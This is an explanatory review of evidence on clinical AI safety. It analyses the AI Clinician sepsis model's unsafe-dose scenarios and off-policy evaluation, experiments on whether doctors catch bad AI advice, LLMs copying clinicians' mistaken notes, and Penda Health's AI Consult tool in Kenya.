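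| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
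| D | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 liters of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The original model made significantly fewer unsafe choices than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C the difference could have been due to chance. The statistical test treated every decision point as independent, although each patient contributed many of them, so it understated the uncertainty.

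The study covers only part of AMLAS, leaving out testing in the field and relying on the 2018 paper for data management. Hawkins and colleagues wrote their guidance mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers, such as labeled scans. Sepsis records don't identify the correct dose. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that AMLAS does not directly fit reinforcement learning, and they propose an adapted version. One reason they give is that safety depends on a sequence of actions, so judging each action separately can miss the danger. Of the four sepsis scenarios, only scenario D, which limits accumulated fluid, takes account of earlier treatment, while the other three each examine a single moment.

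### The 30-point penalty

To make the model safer, Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from its reward each time a doctor in the training records had made one of the four unsafe choices, then retrained it. They chose 30 by trial and error, as a penalty large enough to change the policy.

Clinicians made an unsafe choice at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2 percent. The original model recommended one at 20,079 points and the retrained model at 18,929, or 1.9 percent. The retrained model made 12 percent fewer unsafe choices than clinicians and 6 percent fewer than the original model. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which may correct low blood pressure that the original model would have left untreated.

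Retraining left about 94 percent of the original model's unsafe recommendations in place, probably for two reasons. First, the penalty only lowers the reward for an unsafe choice, so the model will still recommend that choice if the records suggest that it improves survival, which can add up to 200 points. Second, grouping patients into states may weaken the penalty. If one patient in ten in a state has a blood pressure below 55, withholding treatment in that state loses an average of 3 points instead of 30, and the policy gives all ten patients the same recommendation.

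Imrie and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers measure violations separately from the reward and require the policy to keep them below a fixed limit. A hospital could also add a simple filter that blocks any recommendation meeting one of the four definitions. The filter would reduce the number of violations to zero without retraining, because it would check each patient's actual blood pressure. The software would then comply with the hospital's list of hazards, but its advice would be no better in any other situation.

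These counts come from the training records, so they do not show how the retrained model would behave with new patients. The 2022 model may also differ from the 2018 one. Dividing 72 hours into four-hour blocks would give at most about 307,000 decision points for 17,083 admissions. The safety study had more than three times as many, which suggests it used shorter blocks. The top vasopressor level also differed. A hospital would need the same counts for the exact version it planned to install.

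### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

Festor and colleagues also estimated each policy's overall performance. The median value was 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained model and 0 for clinicians. They concluded that the safety penalties had reduced performance only slightly. That conclusion depends on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from data produced by other people's decisions.

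The AI Clinician team used a common method called weighted importance sampling, which weights each past patient by how closely their treatment matched the new policy. For each block of the patient's stay, the method divides the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient got by the probability that doctors would choose it. The product of these ratios is the patient's weight, and the policy's value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards.

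The weights can be very uneven. The 2018 team assumed that the model's preferred combination would be chosen 99 percent of the time, with the other 24 sharing the remaining 1 percent. Suppose doctors chose the preferred combination 20 percent of the time and one particular alternative 30 percent of the time. A patient who got the preferred combination in three consecutive blocks has a weight of (0.99/0.20)³, or about 121. A patient who got the alternative in one block and the preferred combination in the other two has a weight of about 0.03. The first patient counts roughly 3,500 times as much as the second, and the gap can be even larger in real stays, which have more than three blocks.

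The estimate can therefore depend on very few people. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar sepsis model on the same Boston database. Only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients had been treated exactly as its policy recommended. Those patients were not typical, since they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

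In the same study, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors got the highest score under one version of the method. The only patients whose care matches such a policy are those whom doctors saw no need to treat, and most of them survive. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) similarly explains that doctors rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so a policy that did so would match almost none of those who died and would incur few of the penalties for their deaths.

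The method also requires the probability that doctors would choose each dose. Researchers have to estimate this from the records, and the estimate depends on how they group patients. Komorowski and colleagues repeated their comparison with 500 different groupings for the doctors' policy. The AI policy was clearly ahead in 66.4 percent of them, and its advantage was uncertain in the rest. The recommendations can be just as sensitive to grouping. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and reran the clustering from different starting points, the resulting policies agreed on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

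### Why a higher score does not mean more survivors

Developers measure a policy's value in reward points and decide what earns them. The retrained model's score of 90 includes deductions for unsafe choices, while the original model's 99.5 does not. Festor and colleagues expected a lower score for this reason. The 9.5-point gap therefore does not measure lost survival, but it does not rule out a loss either.

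Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula for converting a value into a death rate. If the only rewards are 100 points for survival and minus 100 for death, then

value ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200m),

where m is the share of patients who die, T is the number of blocks in an average stay and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. With the 2018 discount of 0.99 and a stay of 13 blocks, a policy under which nobody died would score about 88. The 99.5 in the safety study is higher than that. Even with no discount at all, it would imply that only one patient in 400 died. The clinicians' score of 0 would imply that half their patients died, whereas about 19 percent of patients in the 2018 Boston cohort died within 90 days. These three values cannot be predictions of survival on this scale, and the difference between them cannot be converted into lives saved.

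The narrow range around the original model's score is not reassuring either. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data, the middle half of the scores were all 99.5 to one decimal place. A few heavily weighted survivors could produce that pattern, because resampling the same records cannot add the patients who are missing from them.

In the 2018 study, mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the model's. This adds little separate support for the model, because Gottesman and colleagues reproduced the pattern with obviously bad policies. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three produced a similar U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the gap was smallest. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so the curve mostly reflects confounding.

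A model can also score well on average but give poor advice where doctors most need help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a different sepsis dosing model on 6,928 patients, also with weighted importance sampling. The model scored 2.97 points higher than clinicians overall but 2.98 points lower than clinicians for patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, although the estimate for those patients was too imprecise to rule out an advantage. The drop between those patients and the rest was statistically significant. When five sepsis experts rated the possible treatments in six complex cases, the model's top recommendation was optimal only about 32 percent of the time.

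Researchers nevertheless continued to rely on such scores. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) introduced AI Clinician II, which scored higher than both its predecessor and doctors on three versions of off-policy evaluation. All three used retrospective records, so their agreement cannot replace observing what happens to patients who receive the recommended doses.

### The exchange with critics

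The AI Clinician drew public criticism within months. Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, examined the doses such a model would give individual patients. They objected that giving no drugs scored better than the doctors' policy in most of the model's versions. They also argued that four-hour blocks are too long for a patient whose blood pressure is falling, and that rewarding the model only for survival ignores dangerous blood pressure during treatment.

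Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the critics had tested a different model. Jeter and colleagues had used 5,366 patients who all received both fluid and vasopressors, so their test left out the decision whether to start a drug. Their main example was a single patient whose doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, probably for reasons the record did not contain. These objections to the attempted replication are fair. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues also defended the survival reward well, noting that earlier trials had found that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output can worsen long-term survival.

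Komorowski and colleagues' answer on the no-drug policy is weaker. They agreed that the policy's high score came from comparing only the healthiest patients, but argued that this could not explain their own model's score because their model recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. Yet a policy that recommends plenty of drugs can still match doctors' decisions mainly in short, uncomplicated stays. Gottesman and colleagues, including three people who co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, had already found this problem with their own learned policy.

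The reply also reported a check of how well the model represents sepsis. In 2.5 million simulated patient stays under the doctors' policy, 22.47 percent of patients died, compared with 22.5 percent in the records. This shows that the model can reproduce average mortality under the treatment doctors gave, but it does not test what would have happened to the same patients under the model's doses.

Komorowski and colleagues emphasized that they had restricted the model to treatments doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended combination. In the other 237, at most 5 percent had. The evidence is thinnest in those 237 states, and recommendations there most need an independent check.

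The two sides disagreed less about whether a hospital should use the system. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and that they had only shown the principle. Festor and colleagues repeated in 2022 that the first version was a proof of concept and not meant for use in the real world as it stood.

### Hand-written hazards as a consequence model

A consequence model is any explicit method of estimating what would happen to a patient if a clinician followed or ignored a recommendation. The four scenarios are a simple one, in which experts wrote down which choices they expect to harm which patients. The model is most useful for catching errors that can score well in off-policy evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because aggressive treatment appears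 in the records alongside many deaths. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a related explanation, which is that doctors' usual treatments for these patients have reliably poor results, while a rare treatment can look good by luck because so few patients received it. Scenario A would flag a policy that left such patients untreated with very low blood pressure, even if the policy scored highly. Anyone can also read the rule, dispute it and rerun the count.

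But the list covers few situations. At most 16 percent of the decision points in the safety study met the conditions of any scenario, so no dose could count as unsafe at the other 84 percent or more. For a patient with an arterial pressure of 65, the model could recommend no treatment or the maximum dose of both drugs, and either recommendation would pass all four tests.

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that many hazards are missing from their scenarios, such as giving rapid fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. In a doctoral thesis at York, Jia examined another hazard, a large jump in vasopressor dose from one step to the next, which can be dangerous even though each dose might be acceptable alone. Choosing scenarios is partly a matter of judgment, and the University of York's project page *Safety of the AI clinician* mentions five, while the published study has four.

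Missing context also causes the opposite error, in which a reasonable decision is classed as unsafe. Clinicians made the "unsafe" choice in more than half of the cases in scenario A, and it is unlikely that all of these were mistakes. These choices were more common in patients with less organ failure, low lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen) and no sedation. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably dying and receiving only comfort care, despite efforts to exclude them. In scenario B, a doctor may deliberately raise the blood pressure of a patient with bleeding around the brain to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries.

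This weakens the comparison between the model and doctors. If a doctor rightly leaves a patient untreated and the model recommends a vasopressor, the count records an error by the doctor and a success for the model. Hawkins and colleagues let developers use an existing system's performance as the standard of acceptable risk, but the clinicians' rate of 2.2 percent is a poor standard when nobody knows how many of the flagged choices were harmful. A panel of intensive care doctors could estimate that share by reviewing a sample of the flagged cases with the full notes.

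The thresholds are also open to dispute. A pressure of 54 counts as dangerously low but 56 does not, although both are below the traditional target of 65. Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison over a range of blood pressure thresholds, which guards against dependence on one arbitrary number but does not resolve the medical disagreement. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, which uses the AI Clinician as its example, notes growing doubt that any single target suits all patients with sepsis. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* adds that doses which look wrong for the average patient could be right for some. A model meant to improve on current practice will sometimes have to depart from it, and a rule based on expert consensus cannot separate helpful departures from dangerous ones.

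The scenarios also do not measure how much harm an unsafe choice would cause. Leaving a pressure of 54 untreated and leaving a pressure of 30 untreated incur the same 30-point penalty in training. Festor and colleagues did not examine whether patients who received the unsafe choices did worse, because that would have raised the same problems as off-policy evaluation. A hospital can use such a list to reject a model that repeatedly makes obviously dangerous recommendations, but it would need evidence from patients to decide whether to rely on the model's other recommendations.

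### Prospective evaluation so far

No prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician in patients appears to have reported results by December 2026, although Imperial College London registered two. The first received a favorable ethics opinion in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, and was to run the system in "shadow mode" at two London hospital trusts, hiding its recommendations from the doctors treating the patients. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* gives a target of 15 participants. Other intensive care doctors would state their preferred doses before and after seeing the model's, which they would rate from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The study would also record missing data, delays and software failures. The registration includes an estimate, based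 on the team's earlier retrospective work, that the system could cut deaths by 10 percent in relative terms.

The second study would have shown the recommendations on bedside computers in four intensive care units. Its registration, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, describes the shadow study as a completed test of safety but gives no findings from it. Imperial last updated the entry in February 2023, when it planned to finish the bedside study that June with 64 participants. One copy of the entry still lists the bedside study as not yet enrolling, and another lists its status as unknown.

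Related work has continued without testing the advice on patients. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues interviewed nine intensive care clinicians and nurses at three London hospitals about the tool, and other researchers have studied doctors' reactions to its advice in simulations. The bedside study would have tested only whether the system could run in a working unit, to prepare for a large randomized trial of patient outcomes. A September 2026 review, *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, finds that most AI models for intensive care are likewise still in development or validation.

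## Experiments on whether doctors reject bad advice

Advisory-only operation protects patients only if clinicians notice and reject bad advice. How often they do so varies widely between experiments, and much of the difference comes from the kind of error. Intensive care doctors stopped more than four-fifths of dangerous drug doses in one simulation, but inexperienced radiologists read only a fifth of mammograms correctly when the software suggested a wrong answer.

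### The Imperial College simulation

Members of the AI Clinician team ran the most realistic of these experiments, which they describe in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. The room contained a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. Each case went as follows:

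1. The doctor assessed the patient and chose an hourly dose of fluid and of vasopressor.
2. The doctor rated their own confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
3. A screen showed the AI's doses with four explanations, and the doctor said how far they agreed.
4. The doctor chose doses again and could again ask for senior help.
5. The doctor said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to give it automatically.

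Each doctor got four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe, so that everyone began with some trust in the system. The researchers invented all the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme. One was to give far more vasopressor to a patient who already had high blood pressure and leaking, infected heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83 percent of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75 to 91) and 29 percent of the 152 safe ones. About 13 unsafe recommendations would therefore have gone ahead. If a request for senior help counts as a stop, doctors stopped 92 percent of the unsafe recommendations, and about six would have gone ahead.

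The paper's abstract gives only the 92 percent figure and calls it rejection, which overstates the result. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40 percent of cases before they saw any AI advice, so some of the requests they made after unsafe advice probably had nothing to do with it. Unsafe advice did prompt some requests, since the rate rose to 57 percent after an unsafe recommendation but was 36 percent after a safe one. But a request protects the patient only if a senior doctor is available and disagrees with the AI.

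Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for help much more often than senior ones (70 percent against 28 percent). The junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations (79 percent against 83 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe dose.

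A doctor can also reject a dose and still be influenced by it. The researchers measured this with a simple ratio:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (AI's dose − initial dose).

Suppose a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10 µg/kg/min, the AI recommends 0.50, and the doctor settles on 0.20. The doctor has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's dose, so the influence is 0.25. The doctor would stop the AI's dose, which would count as a success in the experiment, but the patient would get twice the dose the doctor first planned. In the experiment, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Doctors changed vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although those who changed their doses most also tended to ask for help.

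The setting favored the doctors. They had no competing patients and no time limit, and the researchers allowed about seven minutes per case. The doctors also knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of extreme doses may have inflated the stop rate. The final question may have inflated it too, because asking doctors whether they would stop a recommendation prompts them to look for a reason to do so, and nobody asks them this on a ward.

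### What explanations add

Developers often present explanations as a remedy for bad advice, on the theory that a doctor who can see why the software recommended something can also see where it went wrong. The Imperial doctors wore glasses that tracked their gaze, which let the researchers test part of this theory. The four explanations on the screen were:

- how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
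- the change in short-term mortality it predicted
- the five patient readings that had influenced it most
- the three past cases that had influenced it most

The glasses produced usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The extra attention went mainly to the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose only from 75 to 94, which could be chance, and the researchers later calculated that they had too few doctors to detect a real difference. Doctors also did not look at the chart or the monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe.

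A doctor who has just chosen a dose can see without an explanation that one several times larger is wrong, so this experiment was a poor test of whether explanations help with subtler errors. It does cast doubt on judging explanations by asking doctors how useful they find them. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of individual explanations were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one.

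An earlier experiment by the same group supports the same conclusion. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 written cases each from a pool of 24. Cases came with no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI dose, or an AI dose explained by a list of the readings behind it. Doctors who saw the AI's dose alone prescribed fluid rates that differed by an average of 90 mL an hour from those prescribed by doctors who saw no advice. With the explanation added, the difference was 85 mL an hour. Neither experience nor enthusiasm for AI clearly predicted how closely a doctor followed the advice.

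McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reports a study of whether explanations help clinicians diagnose correctly, which neither Imperial experiment measured. Clinicians judging three diagnoses were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The roughly two-point improvement from adding explanations to the biased model could be due to chance.

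Explaining bad advice gives doctors a reason to follow it. If a screen shows a prediction that a dangerous dose will lower mortality, the doctor must know enough to reject both the prediction and the dose. These experiments suggest that showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation, as the US exemption requires, does little to help them catch errors.

### The Lahore trials

Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested doctors on diagnosis, using errors that were harder to spot. In the first trial, which ran from June to August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six vignettes (short written cases) in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors saw unaltered recommendations,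 and the other half saw recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six vignettes. The registry entry on MedPath describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by a trained doctor.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

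Those averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors offered flawed advice got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct answers probably came from doctors who never read the bad advice.

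The Lahore trial's researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI, so it does not show how much of the gap that bias explains. Even a doctor who spotted a planted error and ignored it would have scored lower, because the other group received the correct suggestion. The result is therefore better read as the difference between good and bad advice than as the harm from bad advice. It does show that this difference remained after 20 hours of training. The biased-model study did include a baseline without AI, and its drop of 11.3 points suggests that bad advice can make doctors perform worse than no advice.

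A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone saw planted errors in three cases. Half the doctors saw the advice alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each case, based on the average score from three LLMs from different model families.

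Qazi and colleagues report that doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true effect could therefore be too small to matter or large enough to justify the effort. Because the doctors got both cues, the trial cannot show how much of the effect came from the general warning and how much from the case-by-case rating, which is much more expensive to run.

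The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would in practice. The researchers put them into ChatGPT's answers by hand, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make them too. When an LLM makes a mistake itself, perhaps because the case is unusual or the medical literature is misleading, other LLMs may well make the same one. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, and a doctor who had learned to trust it would be worse off. A hospital could test this by running the rating on errors its model had made.

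### Errors in mammograms and discharge papers

Specialist expertise only partly protects against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

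| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ten correct suggestions were enough for readers to trust the advice, and even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. According to the review, these figures cannot be applied directly to practice because the suggestions were simulated.

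A trial in a pediatric emergency department has the advantage of using real patients and paperwork. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports its results from a preprint that the researchers posted on medRxiv in October. They randomized 153 children to standard discharge documents or to documents drafted by an LLM that ran on the hospital's own computers. Doctors reviewed each AI draft before signing it. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

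The doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements (82 percent) that the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations (27 percent) that it had expanded wrongly. A single stop rate for all 44 errors would be 55 percent, which is too low for added statements and too high for abbreviations. An added statement stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something the doctor wrote with a plausible medical phrase.

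None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential, which is somewhat reassuring about these particular errors. But with only 58 AI drafts, the trial could have found no serious discrepancies even if the true rate were as high as about 5 percent. The trial also took place at one center, and correcting a summary of past care is a different task from judging advice about what to do next.

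### Why the results differ

The discharge trial gives the best evidence that the type of error matters, because its rates of 82 and 27 percent came from the same department using the same model. The Imperial simulation fits this pattern, since its unsafe doses were extreme and doctors stopped them about as often as the emergency doctors removed unsupported statements. The errors planted in Lahore, by contrast, were designed to be subtle.

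Whether doctors reject bad advice also depends on the task. An intensive care doctor knows roughly what range a vasopressor dose should fall in, so a dose far outside it is easy to notice. A wrong diagnosis from an LLM may be one the doctor would have considered anyway, so the doctor has to work through the case to notice the error. Doctors can still miss moderate dosing errors, though. In the 2023 experiment with written cases, Nagendran and colleagues found that ordinary AI advice shifted doses by amounts that no doctor would call dangerous. A slightly wrong recommendation would probably shift doses in the same way, and hardly anyone would stop it.

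The Imperial doctors also chose a dose before they saw the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with. The Lahore doctors could open ChatGPT's answer at any point. An experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* suggests that the order matters. Laypeople and physicians both deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment, and physicians deferred especially strongly when an LLM's explanation came first.

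A doctor who must write down a decision before seeing the AI's advice saves no time, and some products make that order impossible. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, describes a voice-based assistant that offers suggestions during the consultation, while the doctor is still gathering information and forming hypotheses. The paper also reports a sign of overreliance.

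Fluent text is a plausible fourth reason, but there is less evidence for it. An LLM presents a wrong answer in the same confident prose as a right one, whereas the Imperial system's main output was two numbers. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which well-written but fabricated abstracts persuaded acute care doctors that they should act on the claims. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong advice in both polished and clumsy wording.

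Nobody has varied all these factors in one experiment, so their relative weight is unknown. The 14-point loss in the Lahore study also cannot be compared with the 17 percent of errors missed in the Imperial study, because Lahore scored diagnostic reasoning and Imperial recorded a yes-or-no decision to stop a treatment.

### When the doctor misleads the model

The experiments so far treat the doctor as a check on the AI. But doctors often tell an LLM what they suspect before they ask for its view, and the model may then repeat any mistake they made. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how often this happens. They tested eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using various reasoning settings, which control how much computation a model does before it answers, for a total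 of 21 variants.

Each variant first analyzed the case without notes. It then received the same case with notes from a simulated clinician and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one version, the notes were written at an expert level and included the correct diagnosis. In the other, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed next steps that could delay care or harm the patient. Independent clinicians rated the potential harm of each step on a World Health Organization scale from mild to death.

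Mistaken notes reduced the share of the models' answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 variants. GPT-4o, the model in the first Lahore trial, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with reasoning turned off and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings, but more reasoning did not help every model family.

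The models also repeated many of the harmful steps. The researchers ran each case 20 times per variant and tried a filter that kept a step only if it appeared in more than half the runs.

| Potential harm of the step | Steps repeated, average of all variants | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

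The middle column includes steps that a model repeated in only a minority of its runs, so a doctor who asks once would see fewer of them than the column shows. Some models were much worse than average. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 percent of the steps that could lead to death, compared with 11.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting. The filter removed all such steps for ten variants, but it requires a hospital to pay for many answers to every question. It could also discard a correct suggestion that a model makes only occasionally.

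Correct notes helped every variant, raising the share of answers with the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of that gain was copying, since the notes contained the answer, but Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. They saw similar copying with notes from real clinicians, taken from a 70-participant trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. At least three of GPT-4o's possible diagnoses matched the clinician's in 8.3 percent of cases before it saw the clinician's notes, and in 79.4 percent afterwards.

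Such agreement looks like a second opinion to the doctor. A tired registrar who suspects pneumonia, tells the model so and gets the same diagnosis back has learned very little, but will probably feel more certain. If the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor's own check fails because the error began with the doctor. A hospital that counted only rejected AI advice would never record this error.

Doctors appear less likely to follow wrong AI advice if they reach their own diagnosis before seeing it, but sharing that diagnosis with the model can mislead the model if the diagnosis is wrong. A sensible compromise is for doctors to write down their diagnosis and give the model only the facts of the case. If they do want to share a suspicion, it helps to say they are unsure. In tests on three models, prompts that stated the clinician's uncertainty recovered the accuracy lost to mistaken notes and kept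 the benefit of correct ones.

### From an experiment to a busy ward

Experiments contain far more bad advice than a hospital would tolerate. A third of the recommendations in the Imperial simulation were unsafe, whereas the retrained AI Clinician's recommendations were unsafe, by its developers' definition, at 1.9 percent of decision points. As a rough illustration, suppose a ward receives 1,000 recommendations, 19 of them unsafe, and doctors behave exactly as they did in the simulation. They would stop about 16 of the unsafe recommendations and let three through, but they would also stop about 284 of the 981 safe ones.

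Only about one stop in 19 would then prevent an unsafe dose. Doctors could develop the same fatigue as nurses who answer false sepsis alarms. If their stop rate fell to the 27 percent that the emergency doctors achieved with abbreviations, about 14 of the 19 unsafe recommendations would reach patients. A six-case experiment can't measure this decline, because it would develop over weeks of mostly good advice.

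The 83 percent also comes from unsafe versions of only six patient scenarios. Its confidence interval reflects chance variation in the sample of decisions and does not account for other kinds of error, such as a slightly excessive dose every hour for a day or a missing recommendation. Doctors in the simulation could not commit errors of omission, as FDA uses the term, because the AI always gave them a recommendation to judge.

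A ward has some protections that the simulation lacked. A pharmacist may question the order, a nurse might argue against the AI's dose (the simulated nurse argued for it), and the patient's response over the next hour may reveal the mistake. These protections could make the final rate of harm lower than the doctor's stop rate implies, but a hospital would have to measure them separately. Data from routine care, such as the record of what Kenyan clinicians did with an LLM's advice, can show how often people follow a tool, but experts have to review the advice to establish which of it should have been followed.

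Experiments are more reliable for comparing designs than for predicting how often doctors will reject bad advice. If doctors catch more planted errors with a traffic light than without one, under otherwise equal conditions, the light probably helps with errors of that kind. Experiments can also show which errors doctors miss, so that software or a second reader can check for them.

To measure its own stop rate, a hospital has to compare the AI's original output with the version the clinician approved, and have an independent reviewer identify the errors in both. Counting how often clinicians edit the output is easier but misleading. The emergency doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but still approved 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations.

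## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care

With AI Consult, the clinician decides first and an LLM then checks the decision, which reverses the usual order in advisory-only systems. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic records, and two large studies have compared clinicians with and without it. Reviewers found fewer errors in the notes of clinicians who had the tool, but a randomized trial did not show that their patients had better outcomes.

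### How the tool checks a visit

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus an internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. As the officer fills in the record, the software sends the notes, stripped of identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It does this whenever the officer leaves one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the three signals:

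- Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. In one case from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), an officer had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anemia. The tool flagged that anemia was missing from the diagnosis, and the officer added it.

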